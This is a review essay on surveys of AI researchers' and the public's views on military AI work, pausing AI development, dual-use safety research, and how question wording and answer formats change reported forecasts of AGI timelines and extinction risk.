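With either kind of project, a researcher can disapprove of other people's work, say she would refuse to take part, or actually refuse. Probably far fewer researchers refuse than disapprove because, unlike disapproving, refusing may lose them a job or a grant. Surveys mostly measure disapproval or stated intentions.

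### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report the most detailed figures on military work. In September and October 2019, they asked 524 respondents whether they supported or opposed researchers in their own country doing certain kinds of work for that country's military or intelligence agencies.

Each respondent judged two of three kinds of work, chosen at random. One was lethal autonomous weapons, defined in the question as systems that can target and fire on their own once a person has activated them. Another was surveillance tools that would help intelligence agencies analyse images, video, sound and text. The third was logistics software that would help the military buy, store and transport weapons and food.

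Roughly 300 people judged each kind of work. The last four rows of the table show what they said they would do if their own organisation took on that work, as a share of everyone asked about it.

| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) | −1.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Strongly opposed | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Strongly or somewhat opposed | 74% | 41% | 14% |
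| Would avoid the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Would express concern to a superior | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Would speak out publicly | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Would resign or threaten to | 31% | 11% | 2.5% |

Respondents objected much less to helping an army than to building weapons that choose their own targets. Only 14% opposed working on military logistics, even though the question mentioned transporting weapons. Trust in the military does not explain the low opposition. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents' average trust in the military of the country where they worked to shape AI in the public's interest was 0.8. Among those working in the United States, average trust in the US military was 0.73, compared with 1.56 among the American public.

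None of the questions mentioned a rival country, though mentioning one can change responses a lot, at least among the public. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% of American adults supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53% did if another country was developing them.

Zhang and colleagues asked about personal action only when a respondent opposed other people doing the work, so the 55% who would avoid a weapons project is a minimum. Some of the others may think their country needs such weapons but still not want to build them.

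For each of the three kinds of work, between 72% and 75% of opponents said they would avoid the project. The share who said they would resign or threaten to resign varied more. It was 42% among those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 27% for surveillance and 17.5% for logistics, though the logistics figure represents only about seven people.

These answers may overstate what people would do. Four in five respondents worked in academia, where few can have expected their department to work on autonomous weapons, so most were imagining a situation they were unlikely to face. The phrase "resign or threaten to resign" also combines two different acts, since someone who threatens to resign can still back down.

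The team also asked about a real case, Google's 2018 decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses computer vision in military operations. Google made the decision after thousands of employees protested. Of the researchers surveyed, 59% supported it and 9% opposed it. The question mentioned the employees' ethical concerns but gave no reason for keeping the contract, which may have raised support a little. Respondents could also approve of the decision without giving up anything themselves, because somebody else's employer had made it.

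### How the purpose of a project changes willingness

Company staff are more likely than academics to face such a choice at work. In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked employees of American AI companies about working on projects funded by the Defense Department.

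Between March and May 2020, they emailed about 4,000 people and received 160 answers, a response rate of 4%. In a later comparison, CSET counted 164 answers and put the rate at 1.4%. Of those who gave a general view, 38% felt positive about such projects, 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one of five imaginary contracts, chosen at random, and said how willing they would be to work on it. When the project would predict extreme weather for disaster relief, 86% were willing if the relief was for the United States and 81% if it was for the whole world. When the project would make American soldiers more effective in battle with augmented-reality headsets, which add digital information to what the wearer sees, 42% were willing.

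The other two contracts were for headsets for a joint effort with allies and back-office software for the department. Across all five contracts, 64% were willing, which implies about 55% for these two combined.

The 86% is 18 out of 21 people, and the 42% is eight out of 19. With groups this small, even random samples would be consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 17 to 70 percentage points between the two American contracts. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because average willingness was clearly higher for the humanitarian contracts than for the battlefield ones.

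Even the battlefield contract was fairly mild, since it was for a headset rather than a weapon. Aiken and colleagues did not ask whether respondents would build autonomous weapons, so their results do not contradict the strong opposition that Zhang and colleagues found a few months earlier. In both surveys, most respondents neither accepted nor rejected military work as a whole.

The evidence on basic research is weaker because none of the five contracts was for it. In a pilot version of the survey, 42 people were more positive about accepting Defense Department grants for basic research than for applied research. In the wider survey, most of the 133 people who answered said they would be more willing to work on a project if the funding was only for basic research.

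People may not predict their own reactions well, however. Of the conditions that might make them more willing, respondents most often cited a "global benefit", with humanitarian relief as the example. Yet in the experiment, projects with a global purpose attracted no more people than American ones. Aiken and colleagues suspect that respondents were reacting to the humanitarian example rather than to the word "global". Basic research might also have had less effect in an experiment than respondents expected.

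Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, argue that scientists take more reassurance from the label "basic research" than they should. They cite an analysis of Defense Department grant calls from 2007 to 2023, which found that even calls for basic research could favour proposals that served the department's aims. Some calls gave credit for training students "for the defense workforce". They advise researchers to find other funding where they can.

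A researcher could reply that an army can read her published papers whoever paid for them, so turning down the grant would not keep her results from the military. This is a good answer about her results but a less convincing one about people, because a grant can also give the department trained staff and lasting contacts in universities, which a published paper cannot.

### Reasons for and against

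Aiken and colleagues also asked respondents for the most convincing reason to work on a Defense Department project. About 65% of those who answered in their own words mentioned doing good, often for their country, and 40% mentioned research opportunities or funding. When respondents chose from a list, the benefit they picked most often was interesting problems. Perhaps their written answers gave reasons they would use to persuade others, while their choices from the list reflected what appealed to them personally.

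Respondents gave the same main reason against such projects in both formats. When they answered in their own words, 59% mentioned doing harm, and when they chose from a list, they most often picked discomfort with how the department might use the work. They also complained about paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing, but these mattered mostly to people who already felt positive about the projects.

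The two groups would also respond to different arguments. A greater threat from foreign adversaries would make 40% of those with positive views more willing, but only 9% of those with negative views. Non-combat applications would persuade 25% of the positive group and 45% of the negative group. An appeal to competition with China might therefore make supporters more willing without persuading many opponents. The negative group had only 33 members, so its percentages are rough.

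Some employees could not refuse military work because they do not know who is funding it. Only 17% of respondents said they always knew the source of a project's funding, and 63% worked for a company that had held a Defense Department contract since 2015. Someone who would never join a military project may therefore still work for a military supplier and write code that a colleague later reuses for the army.

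A larger survey by the research organisation RAND covered 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. It found that 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision, but most were comfortable with many other military uses. The response rate was only 1.1%.

CSET points out that RAND asked about comfort with a use, whereas its own survey asked about willingness to work on it. An engineer may be glad that the army has a system and still not want to build it. But CSET goes too far when it describes its own results as an assessment of behaviour, because its respondents were reacting to hypothetical contracts.

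### Letters and resignations

Both surveys predate the current generation of AI models and the recent disputes over military contracts. In February 2026 the Defense Department barred Anthropic from Department work. The company had asked for a contract clause to keep its technology out of mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. OpenAI soon signed a deal for classified work, and Google began negotiating one.

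Employees of Google and OpenAI objected. More than 100 Google AI staff wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits like Anthropic's. Nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google published a joint letter, "We will not be divided" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*).

On 27 April, over 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified military work. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to the Financial Express article *‘We call on you, Sundar’*. They argued that they could neither know about harmful uses of classified work nor stop them. This resembles the main worry in the 2020 survey, but the signatories' demand was broader. Employees who cannot find out what a project is for cannot choose to work on disaster relief but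 not on targeting.

Google signed the deal anyway. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes his attempts to prevent it, including a lunch with Dean. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also left over the contracts. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to the company's current military contracts, not to a speculative AI apocalypse. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that in the same week the BBC discussed the backlash with several DeepMind workers, some of whom had recently resigned.

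These accounts describe only a few departures, compared with more than 600 signatures. Similarly, in 2018 thousands signed the letter against Project Maven and several people resigned. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. The few departures at Google are weak evidence that most of those respondents did not mean it, because they were responding to a decision to research autonomous weapons, while Google's contract was for classified work in general. Google's employees are also a different group from the mostly academic respondents of 2019.

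Counts of resignations also miss quiet refusals. If an employee avoids military work by asking her manager for another project, the news won't report it. Others refuse before they are hired. In the 2020 survey, concerns about the Defense Department had most often affected where people chose to work and which projects they took. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students looking for jobs, uses a more precise question than the earlier surveys, with answers ranging from no concern to avoiding every company with military contracts.

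People with the same convictions also face different penalties for acting on them. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia note that a tenured professor can influence funding decisions that a junior researcher has to accept, and that international students may take greater risks than local ones if they protest. A director with savings can resign more easily than a new engineer on a work visa, so we can't reliably infer who objected most from who resigned.

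Resigning isn't necessarily the most effective form of protest either. In 2018 Google gave up the Maven contract while nearly all the employees who had signed the letter still worked there. But a petition has less force if management expects the signatories to stay whatever it decides, as Google's management may have in 2026.

### Reviewing research before publication

A researcher who worries about misuse can also do the work and withhold part of it. Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that has some chance of doing harm. The lead and senior authors would discuss the ethics of publishing for at least an hour and could decide, for example, to leave something out. When asked to take into account the time this would need, 59% of respondents agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat).

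The proposal was modest because the authors would take part in the discussion and the question did not mention an outside body with the power to forbid publication. Respondents could therefore support it and still oppose a regulator or a journal that kept dangerous results secret. Those who knew more about AI safety, and those who wanted it to have a higher priority, were more likely to agree.

Most respondents also wanted research to be open. While 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of a study's methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Wanting openness is compatible with wanting review if review leads researchers to publish the paper but withhold the model. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing a small version first and the full one eight months later because it feared malicious use. Withholding the model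 helps less when the idea itself is dangerous, since a competent reader could use the paper to build another.

NeurIPS introduced a form of review soon after the survey. For its 2020 conference, it required authors to describe the possible impact of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had examined them. This kind of review happens after the research is done, so it can limit who learns of a result but cannot prevent the work.

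### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Alignment research can be dual-use even if nobody misuses it. A method for seeing why a model makes mistakes can help make it safer, but can also help a company build a more capable one. A researcher who thinks AI is advancing too fast might refuse any project with that side effect.

In AE Studio's 2024 survey, Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers to rate the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." Respondents generally disagreed. They also tended to disagree that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals", although about two-thirds seemed to support slowing or pausing AI development.

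A researcher can disagree with the first statement without accepting much risk of advancing capabilities. Almost any useful research has "some probability" of doing so, and a strict reading of the rule would end most alignment work, including the respondents' own. A researcher who would cancel a project with a 30% chance of speeding up AI might still disagree with a rule that also forbids a project with a 1% chance. The statement also omits how large the advance would be and how much the work would improve safety.

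Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment work could hardly speed it up. That is plausible, but the two statements do not test it. Respondents may instead expect alignment work to speed up capabilities research substantially, and accept this for the sake of safer systems. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask respondents how much they think their work contributes to capabilities and how large a contribution they would accept.

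Respondents also misjudged one another's views when Berg and colleagues asked them to predict the community's answers. They wrongly expected most to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible. They also predicted that the community expected AGI within five years, when most of its members did not. In both cases they overestimated how alarmed their colleagues were. They predicted quite accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising, so the errors did not come from general ignorance of the field.

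One possible reason is that the most worried people write the most about these questions, so their views seem more common than they are. This mistake could lead a young researcher to drop a useful project because she expects disapproval that most of her colleagues do not feel. But researchers who learn that their colleagues are relaxed about side effects may stop checking for them.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy tested opinion on a real funding decision. One of its grantmakers wanted to fund better measurement of what AI agents and other systems built on language models can do. She expected this to bring superhuman AI sooner, because good tests help developers improve their systems and may attract investors by revealing commercial uses. But she thought the benefits were greater, since governments and companies could tie safety precautions to measured abilities.

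She was worried about the "unilateralist's curse". If ten funders can each start a programme and nine think it harmful, the tenth may start it anyway, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. To check that she was not that person, she surveyed 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. They included academics, policy specialists and staff of AI companies.

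Thirty of the 47 people surveyed replied. Asked whether the programme would do more good than harm, 11 answered "positive", 14 "lean positive", four "no idea", one "lean negative" and none "negative". Even if all 17 who did not reply had been opposed, a majority (25 of 47) would still have been in favour.

The wording limits what the answers mean. "Positive" and "lean positive" differed only in how confident respondents were, relative to their confidence on other disputed questions about AI strategy, so a person could choose "positive" and still think the benefit was tiny. The question also told respondents to ignore what else the grantmaker could do with her time. One respondent who answered "positive" thought there was about an even chance that she had something better to do.

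The answers may have been more favourable because the grantmaker explained her own view in the invitation and could see who had replied, and because some recipients probably depended on her employer for funding. Many respondents were also less comfortable with the idea than the final count suggests. 16 of the 30 said their first instinct was to like it, and 11 said they felt torn.

The respondents were approving work that other people would do with Open Philanthropy's money, and they did not have to say whether they would do it themselves. Some also made their approval depend on details. One who leaned positive thought it would be bad to spend $5 million on training an advanced model to act in many game environments, but probably good to spend under $1 million on small adjustments to existing models. Open Philanthropy later invited applications for the funding.

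## How wording and answer format change the result

Survey answers often differ because the questions are about different things, such as the disaster-relief and battlefield contracts in the experiment by Aiken and colleagues. A framing effect occurs when people answer questions about the same thing differently because of the wording or the answer format.

The best evidence of framing effects comes from randomised tests like those in the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts has kept all its versions of the questions because earlier rounds showed that the version affected the answers. Comparisons between separate polls are weaker evidence because the polls usually differ in date, sample and method as well as wording. Nearly all the evidence about the wording of questions on pauses comes from the public, who may be easier to sway than people who work on AI.

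### Giving reasons for a pause

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked them whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69% said they would support it.

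The introduction could have raised support for a pause. People who hadn't heard of the letter learned that many experts were worried, which gave them a reason to worry too. Some respondents may also have inferred which answer YouGov expected and given it. Respondents read no arguments against a pause.

Eleven days later, Elsey and Moss asked 2,444 American adults a more balanced question for the think tank Rethink Priorities (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). They said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and briefly gave the opposing view of others. This time 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

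YouGov's one-sided introduction probably doesn't explain the whole 18-point gap. According to Elsey and Moss, YouGov also tried three versions of the question in a separate poll, and support varied only from 58% to 61%. Support was 60% for the version with a short statement against a pause, and it should have been clearly lower if hearing the other side made a big difference.

Elsey and Moss also offered a neutral answer, which YouGov apparently did not. This may have reduced support, but it should have reduced opposition too. Instead, opposition in their survey was about twice the 13% that YouGov seems to have found.

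Two polls can also disagree when their wording is almost identical. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. Elsey and Moss asked nearly the same question in April and got 70%. Opinion may have changed between the polls, since GPT-4 and the open letter both appeared in March, but the samples also differed. An 18-point gap between two polls is therefore only weak evidence that wording affected the answers. The direction of opinion is much more certain, because supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version of the pause question.

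Nobody appears to have asked AI researchers about a pause both with and without supporting reasons. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested a milder wording change when they asked researchers how much priority society should give to AI safety research. Half the respondents saw four examples of such research, and the other half saw the same four plus a fifth about biased AI. The extra example made no difference. The test was randomised, but an example is much less persuasive than a warning from a thousand experts.

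### The answers on offer

Four polls from around September 2026 seem to disagree about whether people want to slow AI down, pause it or ban part of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* report polls of American adults. The Romanian news site Digi24 describes a six-country poll that the firm Public First ran for Politico. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reports a Data for Progress poll about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

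| Poll | Respondents | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News and YouGov | 2,051 US adults | Included slowing down and stopping completely | Slow down; very few for stopping |
| AP-NORC | US adults | "Too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Politico and Public First | Adults in the US, Canada, the UK, France, Spain and Germany | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue for further benefits | 45–51% for a pause, 30–40% for continuing |
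| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose a described bill | 68% for, 25% against |

Someone who wants AI development to slow down could give the most popular answer in all four polls without changing her mind. She would tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast and tell CBS that she wants a slowdown. Politico's question offers only a pause or continuing as now, so she would choose the pause. She would support the Sanders–Casar bill because it is closer to her view than doing nothing. Reporters could then count her as a supporter of a slowdown, a pause or a ban.

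Politico's two choices probably gave the pause many votes from people like her. CBS's question probably did the opposite, because "stopping completely" is so extreme that anyone with moderate worries would choose to slow down. Neither poll shows how many people would choose a pause if they could also choose a slowdown. Press reports can overstate even simple results. Digi24's article says a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause, but the highest figure it gives for any country is 51%, in Britain, and its figure for Germany is 45%.

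The question on the Sanders–Casar bill combined two measures: a halt to advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and a permanent ban on "superintelligent" systems. Voters who liked only one had to accept or reject both, so the 68% doesn't measure support for either alone. The bill also defines superintelligent systems partly by their ability to resist being shut down, and few people would defend such systems.

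This may help explain a difference among conservatives. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of Republican voters supported the bill, while in Politico's poll 44% of 2024 Trump voters wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. Republican voters and Trump voters are not exactly the same group, and the polls used different methods, so wording can't account for all of the 19-point gap.

Statements that make several claims at once cause a similar problem. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities warns that people who reject the statement may be reacting to its details rather than to the idea of AI risk. For example, someone could think the danger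 is real but disagree that it belongs alongside nuclear war.

A question that allows only one answer doesn't record people's other concerns, as with O'Donovan's question about researchers' main worry. Elsey and Moss found that 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. When respondents had to pick the most likely cause of extinction, only 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gap.

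The closest evidence on how the answer options affect researchers' responses is Cybernews's poll, which offered both a slowdown and a pause. If it had offered only a pause or the current pace, most of those who chose a slowdown might have chosen the pause instead, and the headline would have been that over half of AI researchers wanted to stop.

### Tasks and occupations

Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how a survey defines the milestone. AI Impacts asks some researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task. It asks others about "full automation of labor", when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what will be feasible, not what employers will adopt.

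Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, but researchers' forecasts have put it much later in every round. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance, according to Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
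|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

For December 2024 the reported years are 2042 and 2098, which would narrow the gap to 56 years.

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to more sceptical people having answered about occupations. But the two sets of questions differed in more than one word. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which should make their dates earlier. The people asked about occupations had first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and guessed a date for it.

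Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. The exercise about the last occupation seems a likely cause. A researcher who has just named nursery teaching as the last occupation and predicted its automation in 2120 can hardly predict that all occupations will be automated by 2050. Nobody asked the other group to think of the hardest task. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some people to name the hardest task before they predict HLMI.

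Researchers' views of progress in their own areas fit the HLMI forecast better than the later one for full automation. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This doesn't prove the HLMI forecast right, because machines could match people in most areas of AI research and still be unable to do many jobs.

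The two forecasts are also much closer at the 10% mark than at the 50% mark. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, so people preparing for an early arrival would make fairly similar plans from either forecast. Human-level AI can sound like a problem for today's students or for their grandchildren, depending on which 50% date is quoted. A researcher's opinion of a halt may depend on which of those dates she has in mind.

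The way a poll describes AI may affect how much good the public expects from it, as well as the dates they predict. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Elsey and Moss found that 48% did. They suspect that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine something hostile, but their own poll also offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from, and this again compares two separate polls.

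### Years, percentages and odds

The clearest randomised result on AI researchers is that their forecasts depend on the form of the answer. For every question about dates, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the milestone was by each one. They gave the other half probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. In 2023, those given years put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those given probabilities.

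People may be cautious about any number they have to supply. Someone asked for the probability that HLMI will exist in ten years may give a low one to be safe. Someone asked when the probability will reach 90% has to imagine that HLMI will almost certainly arrive, and may then pick a date within their own lifetime. Neither format is obviously more accurate. The well-known forecast of 2047 combines the two. If AI Impacts had used only one, it would have reported about 2040 or about 2057.

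When the questions stay the same, changes in the forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. In 2022, the combined forecast put HLMI 37 years away. A year later, the forecast was only 34 years even among respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities, the format that produces later dates. The format can't explain that shift, because AI Impacts used both formats in both surveys.

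The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect in a test of the public. Karger and colleagues first asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, making the AI figure 600,000 times smaller.

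Very small probabilities are awkward to write as percentages. A person who thinks human extinction is barely possible may write "1%" because "0.0001%" looks odd, even though 1% is a high chance of extinction. Expressed as odds, 0.0001% is "one in a million", which is an everyday phrase.

But Karger and colleagues also showed ten examples before the question in odds, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). These examples may have lowered the answers through what psychologists call anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and do not move far enough from it. The graduates rated extinction from AI as less likely than a newborn becoming president, which suggests that many were ranking it among rare events rather than estimating its probability.

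In the comments on the institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader thought that experts' high estimates might also be a product of the percentage format. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect for experts, because most had already formed a view, and for people with a good forecasting record, because they were used to probabilities. The reader replied that even a far smaller effect could matter, because if asking for odds reduced AI researchers' typical 5% by a factor of only 100, the headline figure would be 1 in 2,000.

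Grace and colleagues accept that the answer format might also affect their respondents, though they think that training in mathematics may make them less susceptible. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so practice with unlikely events doesn't seem to lower them, but that correlation may have other causes. All three of AI Impacts' wordings of the extinction question ask for a percentage, so their similar results can't show whether asking for odds would change the answer.

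A commenter proposed a way to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the answer format. Four groups of people would each get a different combination of examples, either rare or common (such as a die landing on five), and answer format, either percentages or odds.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Sometimes researchers ask a sound question but misreport the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, regularly asks more than 300 experts for forecasts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

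Critics objected that the panel would be choosing the closest match, so "rapid" could win even if some of its details never came true. They also objected that the experts hadn't given the probability of any scenario happening. The institute had asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030.

The share of experts expected to choose "rapid" is easy to confuse with the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's verdict, because both are percentages. Suppose one expert is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the rest "moderate". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Asked what share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid", both should answer 23%. But the first expert gives "rapid" no chance of being the panel's verdict, while the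 second gives it a 23% chance.

The original report would have been nearly right if the experts had expected the panel to be almost unanimous in 2030. They had little reason to expect that, given how much they disagree now. In November 2025 the institute changed its text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but less useful for judging how likely rapid progress is.

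### Reading an argument first

In 2024 AI Impacts tested whether arguments change people's estimates of the risk from AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes the four polls, which covered about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. They answered by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking on a range. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again. One of the eleven was a control that should have had no effect.

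AI Impacts called the polls "small and scrappy" and the results very confusing. With eleven arguments and 500 people, only about 45 people can have read each one, so a few unusual answers could change the ranking. One argument was that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, and people's estimates went down after they read it. A commenter on AI Impacts' site guessed that people had started with numbers higher than they really believed and then moved towards the 5%, which would mean that the figure influenced them more than the warning did.

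Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) compared several essays on AI risk and also found little evidence that any of them persuaded readers more than the others. This was surprising because the essays concentrated on different steps of the argument. Readers who became more worried overall may have raised their estimates for every step, whether or not the essay had discussed it, but the data were too noisy to confirm this.

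Field asked AI experts to rate nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after a short, randomly assigned reading. The reading was an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a control, a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

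Field takes this as a sign that experts hold firm and coherent views that a few pages of reading cannot change. Some of the experts' comments support him. One complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another that its author had naively extended a graph into the future. Members of the public may be less equipped to argue back in this way.

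However, the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a real shift of half a point on the five-point scale could easily go unnoticed. The people who dropped out may also have been those the reading annoyed most.

People may answer differently after attending an event on the subject, but they have usually chosen to attend. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people at Harvard filled in the same questionnaire before and after a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%. Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so even a large rise could partly reflect politeness to the speaker, not just his arguments.

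The order of questions within a survey can matter in the same way. AI Impacts asked about half its 2023 respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. Thinking about fake videos might lower people's estimates of extinction risk by making extinction seem far-fetched, or raise them by making people gloomier. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can compare the two groups' estimates.

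### What remains untested on researchers

Randomised tests on researchers cover dates against probabilities, tasks against occupations and the wordings of the extinction question. Field's test of short readings belongs with them, though it was small. No published test appears to have varied any of the following for AI researchers:

- whether a question about a pause gives reasons for or against it
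- whether the answers include a slowdown, a pause and a neutral choice
- whether respondents estimate extinction in percentages or in odds

There is no test of how different answer lists change the results, which matters most for claims about policy. There is also no test of how asking for odds changes them, which matters most for claims about risk. AI Impacts could run both tests within its next survey by giving a few hundred respondents a different version.

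### Before quoting a figure

Anyone who wants to cite a survey of AI researchers should check:

- the full question, including any argument, example or assumption that came before it
- the complete list of answers, and whether the quoted percentage adds several of them together
- the survey's definition of terms such as "AGI", "pause" and "catastrophe"
- whether the number is a share of respondents, a probability or a prediction of how others will vote
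- how many people answered that version of the question
- whether the earlier figure in a claimed trend came from the same wording and format

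## Who was asked, and when

Before the Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 5% on nearly the same question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, small changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap. People who choose to attend a discussion of this book are also likely to be worried already.

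Surveys of AI researchers have a milder form of the same problem, because their results depend on whom the organisers invite and who replies.

### Academics, industry staff and safety researchers

The table shows how strongly, on average, the three groups in Field's survey agreed with five statements, from 1 (strongest disagreement) to 5 (strongest agreement).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
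|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

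Academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards calling the risks overstated, while safety researchers clearly disagreed. The average would have been 3.27 if only academics had been surveyed, and 2.42 if the survey had included equal numbers of academics and safety researchers. In the second case, the headline would have been that experts do not think the risks are overstated.

The average for safety researchers is based on only seven people, and the average for industry on 14. Chance is still unlikely to explain the large gap between safety researchers and academics, but it could easily explain the 0.3-point gap between academics and industry. Most of the safety researchers came from one programme, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, where Field carried out the survey. They may have read the same material and discussed it with each other, so their answers are weak evidence about safety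 researchers elsewhere.

At least 20% of the sample agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second. Industry staff did not seem to resent safety research. Of all the groups, they disagreed most with the statement that it wastes time, though by a margin too small to mean much.

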